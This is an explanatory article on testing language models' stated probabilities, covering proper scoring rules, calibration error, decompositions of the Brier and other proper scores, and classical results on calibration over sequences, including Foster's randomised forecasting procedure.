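# Testing an AI system's stated probabilities when the scoring rule is not fixed in advance

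## Stated probabilities, proper scoring rules and calibration

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, or a list of such numbers, that a forecaster states before learning the outcome. Weather services publish them every day, and language models now produce them too. For example, a model that has just answered a factual question can state an 80% probability that its answer is right. Testing such forecasts takes many questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show whether 80% was a good figure. Statisticians have two long-standing methods. One is to give each forecast a penalty using a formula, called a scoring rule, and compare the totals. The other is to collect all the answers marked "80%" and check whether about four in five are right. If the share of right answers roughly matches the stated probability at every stated value, the forecasts are calibrated.

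Scoring stated probabilities requires choosing a formula, and infinitely many are defensible. Someone who relies on an answer only when its stated probability is above 95% will lose a different amount from the same misstated probability than someone who needs only a guess better than a coin toss. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, proposed avoiding this choice by judging forecasts on their worst result under any bounded scoring rule that rewards honesty.

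### Where a language model's probability comes from

A verbalised probability is one that the model writes in its reply. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), for instance, prompted the model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and took the number in the reply. Language models generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A token-level probability is the probability that the answer receives in this distribution, and anyone with access to the distribution can look it up.

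Scoring an answer several tokens long requires choosing how to combine the token probabilities. Suppose an answer's three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of generating exactly that string. Long answers have low products, so many researchers normalise for length; Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, which here is 0.71. Neither figure is necessarily the probability that the answer is correct, since a model can divide its probability among several phrasings of the same correct answer. The score also depends on the preceding text. When Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them, the average token score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had produced the answer.

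The two kinds of probability overlap somewhat, because a written "95%" itself consists of tokens. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses this overlap by averaging over the digits the model could have written at each position, weighted by their probabilities, whereas the usual method keeps only the digits the model wrote. An evaluator still has to say which kind is being tested. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users and downstream software see only the generated text, so they act on the verbalised figure, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that calibration differs between the two kinds on the same questions.

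Stated probabilities also differ in what they are about. "My answer is right" is a yes/no event, with K = 2 possible outcomes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the token probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled to sum to one, form a forecast over K = 4 outcomes. The forecasts (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) both give "my answer is right" a probability of 0.7, but only the second rules out C and D.

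### Proper losses

A forecast is a vector p of K probabilities, and the outcome is a vector y with a 1 in the position of whatever happened and 0 elsewhere. A loss ℓ(p, y) is the penalty for stating p when y happens. The loss is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution can never lower the expected penalty by stating a different one. It is strictly proper if stating any other distribution always raises the expected penalty.

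Some natural-looking penalties fail this test. Suppose a yes/no event has a true probability of 0.8 and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). An honest forecast of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while a forecast of 1 averages only 0.2, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, because the honest forecast then averages 0.16 and the forecast of 1 still averages 0.2. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a similar warning about the "linear score" for continuous quantities, which rewards forecasters by the probability density they gave the observed value and encourages them to overstate the density at its peaks.

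Three strictly proper losses recur in the literature. Let ⟨a, b⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries, so ⟨p, y⟩ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Let ‖p‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of p.

- Brier (squared) loss: ½‖p − y‖²
- Spherical loss: −⟨p, y⟩ / ‖p‖
- Logarithmic loss: −ln⟨p, y⟩

With two outcomes, the Brier loss is the squared distance used above. The table gives all three for a four-option question at three levels of confidence in the favourite option.

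| Forecast | Brier: favourite right / wrong | Spherical: right / wrong | Logarithmic: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 / 0.66 | −0.97 / −0.14 | 0.36 / 2.30 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.001 / 0.96 | −1.00 / −0.01 | 0.03 / 4.61 |
| (0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.000 / 1.00 | −1.00 / −0.00 | 0.00 / 9.21 |

The Brier loss is never more than 1 and the spherical loss never more than 0, however confident the mistake. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches 0, and is infinite if that probability is 0.

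A criterion that covers all proper losses at once has to cap their size. A proper loss multiplied by a thousand is still proper, so without a cap the worst case over all of them could only be zero or infinity. Kleinberg and colleagues consider only losses between −1 and 1. The Brier and spherical losses fit this range, but the logarithmic loss is unbounded, so no rescaling can make it fit. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) excludes it for the same reason. This is a real limitation because developers pretrain language models on the logarithmic loss.

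The logarithmic loss is unbounded, but for yes/no events an evaluator can partly remedy this by clipping every forecast to lie between 0.001 and 0.999 before taking logarithms. The clipped loss is still proper, and its values span about 6.9 units, so a shift and a division by 3.45 bring it into the range from −1 to 1. Any guarantee for losses in that range then applies to the clipped loss, with a bound 3.45 times as large.

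### Every proper loss comes from a concave function

The whole family has a simple description, which goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971 and which Gneiting and Raftery proved rigorously for finitely many outcomes. They treat scores as rewards and use convex functions. For losses, the sign flips and the functions are concave, as in the version that Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024), in *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, state: a loss is proper exactly when some concave function f satisfies

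ℓ(p, y) = f(p) + ⟨g, y − p⟩,

where g is a supergradient of f at p. A supergradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches f at p and lies nowhere below it; in symbols, f(q) ≤ f(p) + ⟨g, q − p⟩ for every q. Where f is smooth, g is the ordinary gradient.

To see that every loss of this form is proper, suppose the true distribution is q and the forecaster states p. The average of y is then q, so the expected loss is f(p) + ⟨g, q − p⟩. By the inequality above, this is at least f(q), which is the expected loss of an honest forecaster. Conversely, take any proper loss and fix a forecast p. Its expected loss is a linear function of the true distribution q. Because an honest forecast always has the lowest expected loss, the honest forecaster's expected loss, as a function of q, is the pointwise minimum of these linear functions over all forecasts, and is therefore concave. The linear function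 for p touches it at p.

When there are two outcomes, the Brier loss can be shown on a graph with the true probability q of the event on the horizontal axis. The curve f(q) = q(1 − q) is an arch that starts and ends at zero and peaks at 0.25. Its height is the average loss from stating the true probability. A forecast of 0.8 corresponds to the straight line that touches the arch at q = 0.8. The line's height at q is the average loss from stating 0.8 when the true probability is q. It is 0.04 at q = 1, which is the loss if the event happens, and 0.64 at q = 0, which is the loss if it does not. At q = 0.6 the line is at 0.28 and the arch is at 0.24, so stating 0.8 instead of 0.6 adds 0.04 to the average loss. The arches of some other proper losses have straight stretches, along which all forecasts receive the same loss, and corners, at which the loss jumps.

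The picture also shows the problem with the logarithmic loss. Its arch is the entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which peaks at about 0.69 but is vertical at both ends, so the tangent at a forecast near 1 is very high at the opposite edge. If a loss stays between −1 and 1, the slope of its arch stays between −2 and 2, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, because the slope is the difference between the losses at the two edges.

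### Calibration, the base rate and regret

The standard illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. A calibration curve plots the observed proportion against the stated probability, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve lies on the diagonal. Dawid cautioned that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is also calibrated, even though those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

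Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the distance from the diagonal into one number. For each stated probability, take the absolute gap between it and the true frequency of the event given that forecast; then average the gaps, weighting each by how often the forecaster used that probability. Practitioners usually group nearby forecasts into bins first. For a forecast over K outcomes, Luo and colleagues compare the whole stated distribution with the whole distribution of outcomes and add up the K gaps, which demands a good deal more than getting the favourite's probability right. (With two outcomes their sum counts the same gap twice.)

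In a made-up case with T = 1,000 answers, a model writes "80%" on 600 of them, of which 420 (70%) are right, and "50%" on the other 400, of which 200 (50%) are right. If we treat these observed proportions as the true frequencies, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Losses need a yardstick before they mean anything, since hard questions produce high losses for everybody. The usual one is the base rate β, the overall frequency of each outcome in the evaluated set; in the example, 620 right answers out of 1,000 give 0.62. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of stating β every time:

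Reg(ℓ) = Σ ℓ(pₜ, yₜ) − Σ ℓ(β, yₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Positive regret means that a constant forecast would have done better. The best constant, β, is known only in hindsight, so it is harder to beat than it may look. Luo and colleagues show that β is the best fixed forecast under every proper loss, and testing under an unknown scoring rule depends on this property. It holds because a constant forecast's average loss over the set equals its expected loss when the outcome is drawn from β, and under a proper loss, forecasting β minimises that expected loss. The evaluator can therefore change the loss and still compare the system against the same constant.

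In the example, the model's forecasts have a total Brier loss of 232, and forecasting the base rate gives a loss of 235.6. The regret is therefore −3.6, slightly in the model's favour.

### Users in place of scoring rules

A user might use those forecasts to decide whether to rely on each answer. Relying on a right answer gains 0.25, relying on a wrong one loses 0.75, and ignoring an answer gains nothing, so relying produces a gain on average when the probability of a right answer exceeds 0.75. The user therefore relies on the 600 answers marked "80%", gaining 105 from the 420 right ones and losing 135 from the 180 wrong ones, for a net loss of 30. Had the user seen only the base rate of 62%, they would have ignored every answer and lost nothing, even though the base rate has a worse Brier loss than the model's forecasts.

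The user's result is itself a score. In general, suppose a user gets utility u(a, y) from taking action a when y happens, and let a(p) be the best action if p is the true distribution. Define the loss of a forecast as ℓ(p, y) = −u(a(p), y), the negative of the utility the user gets by acting on it. This loss is proper because, when p is true, a(p) is by definition at least as good as the action chosen for any other forecast. For the user above, the concave function f is 0 up to a probability of 0.75 and falls in a straight line from there. Its only corner is at the threshold where the user's decision changes.

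Conversely, Foster and Hart prove that every proper loss arises from some utility function, by treating the forecasts themselves as the user's actions and setting u(p, y) = −ℓ(p, y). A user with finitely many actions produces a piecewise-linear f, while smooth losses such as the Brier loss correspond to a continuum of actions. Restricting attention to proper losses excludes no decision problem, because, as *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) observes, any loss becomes proper once the user responds optimally to the forecast. These results assume that users take forecasts at face value, so they don't cover someone who has learned to read this model's "80%" as 70%.

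An evaluator who does not know the scoring rule therefore does not know the users, and picking one rule amounts to guessing who they are. In the two-outcome case, Gneiting and Raftery describe the Brier loss as giving equal weight to users at every decision threshold, whereas the logarithmic loss gives heavy weight to those with thresholds near 0 or 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any single bounded proper loss, some forecasts have essentially no regret under that loss but leave some other user with regret that grows in proportion to T, the number of forecasts.

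Calibrated forecasts avoid this problem. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes calibration as a guarantee that forecasts are trustworthy for every decision maker who maximises a payoff. It is much less clear whether the converse holds, so that if a model's regret is small under every bounded proper loss, 80% of the answers it gives with "80%" confidence are right. Another question is how many forecasts T an evaluator must collect to certify either property to within an average error ε per forecast, particularly as the number of possible outcomes K grows.

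## How one score mixes calibration with refinement

A forecaster can get a low loss by stating accurate probabilities, or by separating likely events from unlikely ones so well that inaccurate probabilities add little to the loss. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier loss splits exactly into three terms, one for each of these qualities and one for the difficulty of the questions.

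### Murphy's split of the Brier score

Group the T forecasts by stated probability. For each stated probability p, let n be the number of times the forecaster used it and q the share of those cases in which the event happened. In the form given by Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the average Brier loss equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

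- Reliability = Σ (n/T)(p − q)²
- Resolution = Σ (n/T)(q − β)²
- Uncertainty = β(1 − β)

and the sums run over the distinct stated probabilities. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster and resembles the ECE, with squared gaps in place of absolute ones. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the base rate β, and it lowers the loss. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

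The derivation uses the fact that the mean squared distance of some numbers from a point is their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to the point. The outcomes in a group are zeros and ones with mean q and variance q(1 − q), so the group's average loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging (p − q)² over the groups gives reliability, and averaging q(1 − q) gives the variance within groups. The variance of all the outcomes together, β(1 − β), is the uncertainty. It equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them, which is the resolution, so the variance within groups is uncertainty minus resolution.

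Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% for five answers, of which four are right, and 40% for the other five, of which one is right. The base rate is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.25. Reliability is ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.025, and resolution is ½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.3² = 0.09. The average Brier loss is 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.185, the same as the mean of the ten squared errors.

Siegert reaches the same terms by comparing the losses of three sets of forecasts. Replacing the forecasts 0.9 and 0.4 with the observed frequencies 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.185 to 0.16, and this difference of 0.025 is the reliability term. Always forecasting the base rate gives a loss of 0.25, which is the uncertainty term. The recalibrated forecasts' loss is 0.09 lower than that, which is the resolution term. The regret per forecast is reliability minus resolution, or 0.025 − 0.09 = −0.065.

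| Forecasts for the same ten answers | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (one right) | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.185 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 for the five right answers, 0.25 for the five wrong ones | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 has the worst score, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of 0.75 and 0.25 are the worst calibrated of the four but have by far the best score. They separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly, and anyone who noticed this could change them to 1 and 0. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) regard this sorting as the part of the score that shows expertise.

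### The same split for any proper loss

*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves that every proper score for yes/no events splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and states that the result extends to events with more than two outcomes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives the version for K outcomes step by step.

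Both parts are visible on the arch f, whose height f(q) is the average loss of an honest forecaster when the true distribution is q. Bröcker calls this height the entropy. Let d(p, q) be the extra average loss from stating p when the truth is q, which is the gap at q between the arch and the line that touches it at p. This divergence is (p − q)² for the Brier loss with two outcomes, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), for the logarithmic loss. In a group with forecast p and observed frequencies q, the average loss is the height of p's line at q, or f(q) + d(p, q). Averaging over the groups gives

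average loss = Σ (n/T) d(p, q) + Σ (n/T) f(q).

The divergence term is the loss due to miscalibration. The entropy term is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration, and it is lower for more refined forecasts. Foster and Hart show in *Proper Calibeating* that the identity holds exactly on any finite sequence, and that the entropy term is the lowest loss achievable by relabelling the groups.

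Murphy's three terms return once the base rate enters the comparison. The line that touches the arch at β is straight, so its average height over the groups equals its height at the average frequency. That average is β itself, where the line meets the arch. Hence f(β) = Σ (n/T)[f(q) + d(β, q)], and so, for every proper loss,

regret per forecast = Σ (n/T) d(p, q) − Σ (n/T) d(β, q).

A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore never has positive regret under any proper loss. Negative regret under a single loss does not show that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, however, because it requires only that the resolution term exceed the reliability term. The relative size of the two terms also depends on the loss. In the ten-question example, the reliability term offsets 28% of the resolution under the Brier loss (0.025 against 0.09) and 35% under the logarithmic loss (0.068 against 0.193).

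### When every proper loss prefers the same forecaster

Calibrated forecasters all have a reliability term of zero, so their scores differ only in refinement. DeGroot and Fienberg call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could add random noise to them and produce calibrated imitations of B's. For example, noise can be added to the table's calibrated forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2. Each 0.8 becomes 0.65 with probability ¾ and 0.35 with probability ¼, while each 0.2 becomes 0.35 with probability ¾ and 0.65 with probability ¼. The event then happens in ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.2 = 65% of the cases announced as 0.65. The new forecasts are calibrated, but adding the noise has lost information.

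DeGroot and Fienberg show that A is at least as refined as B exactly when the average of every convex function of the forecasts is at least as high for A as for B. Equivalently, A's average entropy is no higher than B's for every concave entropy function f. Since every proper loss comes from such an f, every proper loss ranks A at least as high as B, and every strictly proper loss ranks A higher unless the two use the same forecasts equally often. A forecaster who always states the base rate is the least refined, and one who states only 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined.

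The ordering does not rank many pairs of forecasters against each other. Suppose five of ten questions have the answer yes. Forecaster A states 0.8 five times and 0.2 five times, and is calibrated. Forecaster B states 1 twice and 0 twice, correctly each time, and states 0.5 for the remaining six questions, three of which have the answer yes. The table includes two users who can bet on yes or abstain. One gains 0.5 from a correct bet and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, and the other gains 0.25 and loses 0.75.

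| Average loss per question (lower is better) | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.160 | 0.150 | B |
| Spherical | −0.8246 | −0.8243 | A |
| User with a threshold of 0.5 | −0.150 | −0.100 | A |
| User with a threshold of 0.75 | −0.025 | −0.050 | B |

B helps the cautious user because the forecasts it makes with certainty are always right, while A helps the user who needs only better-than-even odds on as many questions as possible. Foster and Hart also give a pair of perfectly calibrated forecasters that the Brier and spherical losses rank differently. For yes/no events, DeGroot and Fienberg give a short list of inequalities that determines whether one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another. Checking the list amounts to comparing the two forecasters for a two-action user at each possible threshold. They found no list that could be checked as directly for three or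 more outcomes.

The ordering does not rank miscalibrated forecasters. Bröcker notes that even if forecaster A's forecasts contain all the information in forecaster B's, a score may rank B first, because A's miscalibration can outweigh its better resolution.

### A better Brier score and a worse result for the user

This tradeoff between miscalibration and refinement explains how the forecasts for the 1,000 answers could beat the base rate on Brier loss and still leave a user worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues give a starker case in Theorem 4, where half of the T events happen. The forecaster states only 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, both when the event happens and when it doesn't. Each wrong forecast has a Brier loss of 1, so the average loss is 0.2, which is 0.05 below the base rate's 0.25.

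A user now bets for or against each event at 9-to-1 odds. Betting for the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and betting against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Betting for the event is therefore better whenever its probability is above 0.1. A user who knows only the base rate of 0.5 always bets for the event and gains an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 per round. A user who trusts the forecasts bets against the event whenever the forecast is 0, and gains an average of 0.36 − 0.09 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.3 per round. Following the forecaster with the better Brier score therefore costs the user 0.1 per round.

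Splitting the score into reliability and resolution explains the reversal. Events given a forecast of 1 happen 80% of the time, and events given a forecast of 0 happen 20% of the time. Under the Brier loss, the reliability term is 0.04 and the resolution is 0.09, so the forecaster comes out 0.05 ahead. For the bettor, both 80% and 20% are above the 10% threshold, so perfectly recalibrated forecasts would lead to the same bet every time. Resolution therefore has no value to the bettor, and miscalibration accounts for the full loss of 0.1.

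Choosing a different score would not solve the problem, because every bounded proper loss has the same weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 5 by starting from any such loss and constructing a second one that reveals the weakness. If the original loss has a straight line for its arch, all forecasts have the same total loss and the claim is trivial. Otherwise, they suppose that half the events happen and that the forecaster states only 0 or 1. This forecaster beats the base rate if it makes no errors and loses to it if it makes only errors, so its regret is exactly zero at some error rate in between. They then cut off the top of the arch slightly above the straight line that joins its two ends. The arch is unchanged near its ends, so forecasts of 0 and 1 keep their losses. The base-rate forecast of 0.5 lies under the cut, so its loss falls and the forecaster's regret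 becomes positive.

Under the Brier loss, regret is zero at an error rate of 25%. Cutting at a height of 0.05 lowers the base rate's average loss from 0.25 to 0.05 but leaves the forecaster's at 0.25, a regret of 0.2 per forecast. The new loss treats all probabilities between about 5% and 95% alike, so once again the forecaster gets no credit for refinement that would have offset its errors.

### Information that the forecast leaves out

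The entropy term still combines two things: the unpredictability of the outcomes and the information that the forecaster had but did not pass on. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate them by comparing levels of information. A user sees only the forecast, whereas the forecaster saw the features of the case, such as the text of the question. Let q be the frequency of the event given the forecast and r its frequency given the features. For any proper loss,

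expected loss = E d(p, q) + E d(q, r) + E f(r),

where E denotes an average over cases. The middle term is the grouping loss, the cost of giving the same forecast to cases with different probabilities. (An earlier four-term split by Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, also contains a grouping loss.) The last term is irreducible for anyone limited to these features, though a forecaster with better data could lower it.

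In one of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's examples, half the cases have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance, and the forecaster always states 50%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the reliability term is zero. The Brier loss of 0.25 consists of 0.16 in grouping loss and 0.09 in irreducible uncertainty, and a calibration curve shows neither. Recalibration cannot remove the 0.16 of grouping loss, because it gives the same new forecast to every case that had the same old one. When they recalibrated three simulated classifiers, the reliability terms fell nearly to zero and the grouping losses barely moved. Giving the classifier a second feature did reduce the grouping loss.

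The average of two calibrated forecasts can also be miscalibrated. Suppose two forecasters each state 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both state 0.25, always happens when both state 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is calibrated, but their average is not, because the event never happens when the average is 0.25.

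Recalibration has to estimate the frequencies from data, and it can make the score worse. On a dataset of German credit applicants, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's recalibration lowered a logistic regression's logarithmic loss from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised a random forest's from 0.52 to 0.63.

### Calibration errors built from a score

An evaluator can discard the refinement part and report only the divergence, E d(p, q). Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, call this quantity a proper calibration error. If the loss is strictly proper, the error is zero only for a calibrated forecaster. With more than two outcomes, many common measures lack this property, including the usual ECE, which checks only the highest stated probability. Gruber and Buettner prove that these measures can all be zero while the stated distributions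 are far from the true conditional ones. With ten outcomes, the root-mean-square distance between them can be at least 0.94, out of a possible 1.41.

Computing the divergence is difficult because it requires the true frequency q for each forecast. Forecasts with many decimal places, such as most token-level probabilities, may never repeat. If none do, every group contains one case, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and Murphy's formula assigns the whole Brier loss to reliability for any forecaster. Binning creates larger groups, but Siegert points out that the three terms then add up to the loss of the bins' average forecasts, which generally differs from the loss of the original forecasts. Even with repeated forecasts, Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the split computed on a sample overestimates how good the score could be after recalibration.

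Gruber and Buettner use the score itself as an upper bound on calibration error. Entropy under the Brier loss is never negative, so the average Brier loss is at least as large as its reliability term. A Brier loss near zero therefore guarantees near-calibration in the squared sense, but few hard questions allow a loss that low. The constant forecast of 0.5 in the first table has no calibration error, but its bound is 0.25.

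The bound is more useful for measuring a change. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Like any method that never merges two different forecasts into one, it leaves the groups, and hence the refinement, unchanged. The drop in average loss therefore equals the drop in calibration error, so the evaluator can measure the improvement without estimating any conditional frequencies.

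Gruber and Buettner tested this on image classifiers by recalibrating each model once and then varying only the size of the test set. Estimates of the improvement based on the square root of the Brier loss stayed nearly constant. Those based on the ECE and the other standard measures changed with test set size, and on small sets some indicated that recalibration had made a model worse. The ECE estimate for an unchanged model also tends to fall as the test set grows, because the ECE counts chance deviations in small groups as miscalibration. This effect is strongest for the best-calibrated models.

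## Calibration on a sequence, and passing the test without knowledge

How hard it is to be calibrated depends on where the outcomes come from and whether the forecaster sees them along the way. In a sampled evaluation, an evaluator draws questions at random from some population, and the model answers all of them before learning any results. On a sequence, the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, as a weather service does. The outcomes need not follow any stable pattern, and an adversary who wants the forecasts to fail may even choose them. Most classical theorems concern sequences, and only some of their conclusions hold for sampled questions.

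### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

In a 1982 paper, Dawid considers a forecaster with one probability distribution, Π, over everything that might happen. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at the stated odds is sure to lose money. Each day's forecast is the probability of rain under Π, given everything learned so far. Dawid proves that this forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

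The theorem also applies to any subsequence of days (a test set) picked by a rule that decides on each day before its outcome is known. The rule may use past outcomes and the forecast itself, so "days with a forecast near 30%" and "days after a rainy day" both qualify. Among the days picked up to day k, let pₖ be the proportion with rain and πₖ the average forecast. If the rule picks infinitely many days, pₖ − πₖ tends to 0 with probability 1 under Π. The rule must decide in advance because otherwise it could pick only dry days, and pₖ would be 0 regardless of the forecasts.

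The proof uses the fact that, under Π, each day's error (outcome minus forecast) has mean zero whatever happened before. The total error over n selected days is therefore typically of order √n, so the average error shrinks to zero as n grows.

Subsequences can expose mistakes that the calibration curve misses. Dawid's example is a forecaster who thinks days are independent with an unknown chance of rain, and states (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r rainy days out of n. The forecasts settle at the long-run frequency of rain and look calibrated even if rain comes in spells. Checking only the days that follow a rainy day reveals the error.

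The theorem does not carry over to a model that answers a batch of questions without seeing results. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but one without this feedback expects it only under a further condition. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and the forecaster considers the two cases equally likely. If asked for 1,000 forecasts in advance, a coherent forecaster states 50% each time, but is almost certain that the frequency of heads will be close to either 20% or 80%.

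Dawid found the theorem troubling. A coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated, but no realistic forecaster is. A coherent forecaster also can't learn from a bad record. If it has rained on 20% of the days marked "30%", the forecaster can't switch to saying 20%, because today's 30% already reflects that record. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distributions as tentatively as they would a statistical model and replace them when they fail, even though this is incoherent.

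In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that no finite run of outcomes contradicts a claim about a limit. Dawid later accepted a similar point about practicality. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls a falsification criterion that relies on probabilities of exactly 1 "completely unachievable".

### An adversary for every deterministic forecaster

The dilemma would disappear if some coherent distribution were calibrated on every possible sequence. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none does. In Oakes's construction the weather depends on the forecast. After a forecast x of at most 0.5 it rains with probability x + 0.5, and after a higher forecast it rains with probability 1 − x. No forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is given. For example, it rains on 80% of the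 days marked "30%" and on 20% of the days marked "80%".

In his reply to Oakes, Dawid describes a simpler adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses the outcome by at least 0.5, so the ECE is at least 0.5. Mark Schervish showed in the same year that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences. Anyone who knows a deterministic forecaster's rule can work out the whole sequence in advance, so the adversary doesn't have to react in real time.

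Dawid responded by asking which forecasts fit a given sequence, rather than looking for a method that works on every sequence. He tested forecasts on every subsequence that a computer program could select without foresight. Two computable forecasting methods that both pass all these tests must eventually agree, so the tests would determine the probabilities. The malicious sequence remains awkward because if the forecaster's rule is computable then so is the sequence, and a different program could predict it perfectly. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid treats overall agreement between forecasts and outcomes as a minimal "sanity check" that discredits forecasts that fail it but gives little support to those that pass.

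This adversary is absent from an ordinary sampled evaluation, because the right answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the probability a model states. It can return if someone selects questions after seeing the model's results. A benchmark of only those questions the model got wrong with 90% confidence will show terrible calibration, however well calibrated the model is overall.

### How randomising defeats the adversary

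Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can pass the calibration test despite the adversary by drawing each forecast at random. The adversary may know the distribution of the draw, but has to choose the outcome before seeing the forecast.

Foster published a simpler proof in 1999, which Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, outlines. The forecaster does the following.

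1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal bins, and state only their midpoints.
2. Keep a record for each bin. If events have been too frequent for the bin, its excess is the number of events minus the number expected at its upper edge. If they have been too rare, its shortfall is the number expected at its lower edge minus the number of events.
3. If some bin has neither an excess nor a shortfall, state its midpoint. Unused bins qualify.
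4. Otherwise, the bottom bin must have an excess and the top bin a shortfall, since frequencies can't go below 0 or above 1. Somewhere between them, a bin with an excess lies directly below a bin with a shortfall. Choose one of these two at random, with chances inversely proportional to the sizes of the excess and the shortfall.

Suppose the forecaster uses ten bins and has stated 0.35 twenty times, and the event happened ten of those times. That bin's upper edge is 0.4, which would give eight events, so the excess is 2. Suppose the forecaster has also stated 0.45 twenty times, and the event happened four of those times. That bin's lower edge is also 0.4, so the shortfall is 4. If every other bin is off as well, the forecaster now states 0.35 with probability ⅔ and 0.45 with probability ⅓.

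The proof tracks the sum of the squared excesses and shortfalls. If the event happens, the excess of 2 grows by 0.6 with probability ⅔, which adds 2 × 2 × 0.6 × ⅔ = 1.6 to the expected sum, to first order. The shortfall of 4 shrinks by 0.6 with probability ⅓, which subtracts 2 × 4 × 0.6 × ⅓ = 1.6. If the event doesn't happen, both steps are 0.4 in the opposite direction, and the first-order changes cancel again. So whichever outcome the adversary chooses, each forecast adds only the square of a single step to the expected sum. That square is at most 1, so after T forecasts the expected sum is at most T.

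By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excesses and shortfalls of m bins then add up to at most √(mT) on average. Stating midpoints adds at most half a bin's width per forecast, or T/(2m) in all. The expected total calibration error is therefore at most

√(mT) + T/(2m),

and choosing m close to T^(1/3) makes both terms of order T^(2/3). For a million forecasts and 100 bins, the bound is 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000, which corresponds to an ECE of 0.015.

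Sergiu Hart's proof is less constructive but gives a reason to expect the result. If the adversary had to announce the chance of the event before each forecast, the forecaster could repeat that chance, rounded to a grid, and the only errors would come from rounding and luck. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the order of play doesn't change the value of the game if both players can randomise, so some forecaster who never hears the announcement can do just as well. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) describes the same argument for a more general problem.

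Foster's procedure uses only its own tallies, so it would work the same way for rain, elections or the correctness of answers. A low calibration error on an arbitrary sequence is therefore no evidence that the forecaster knows anything about the subject.

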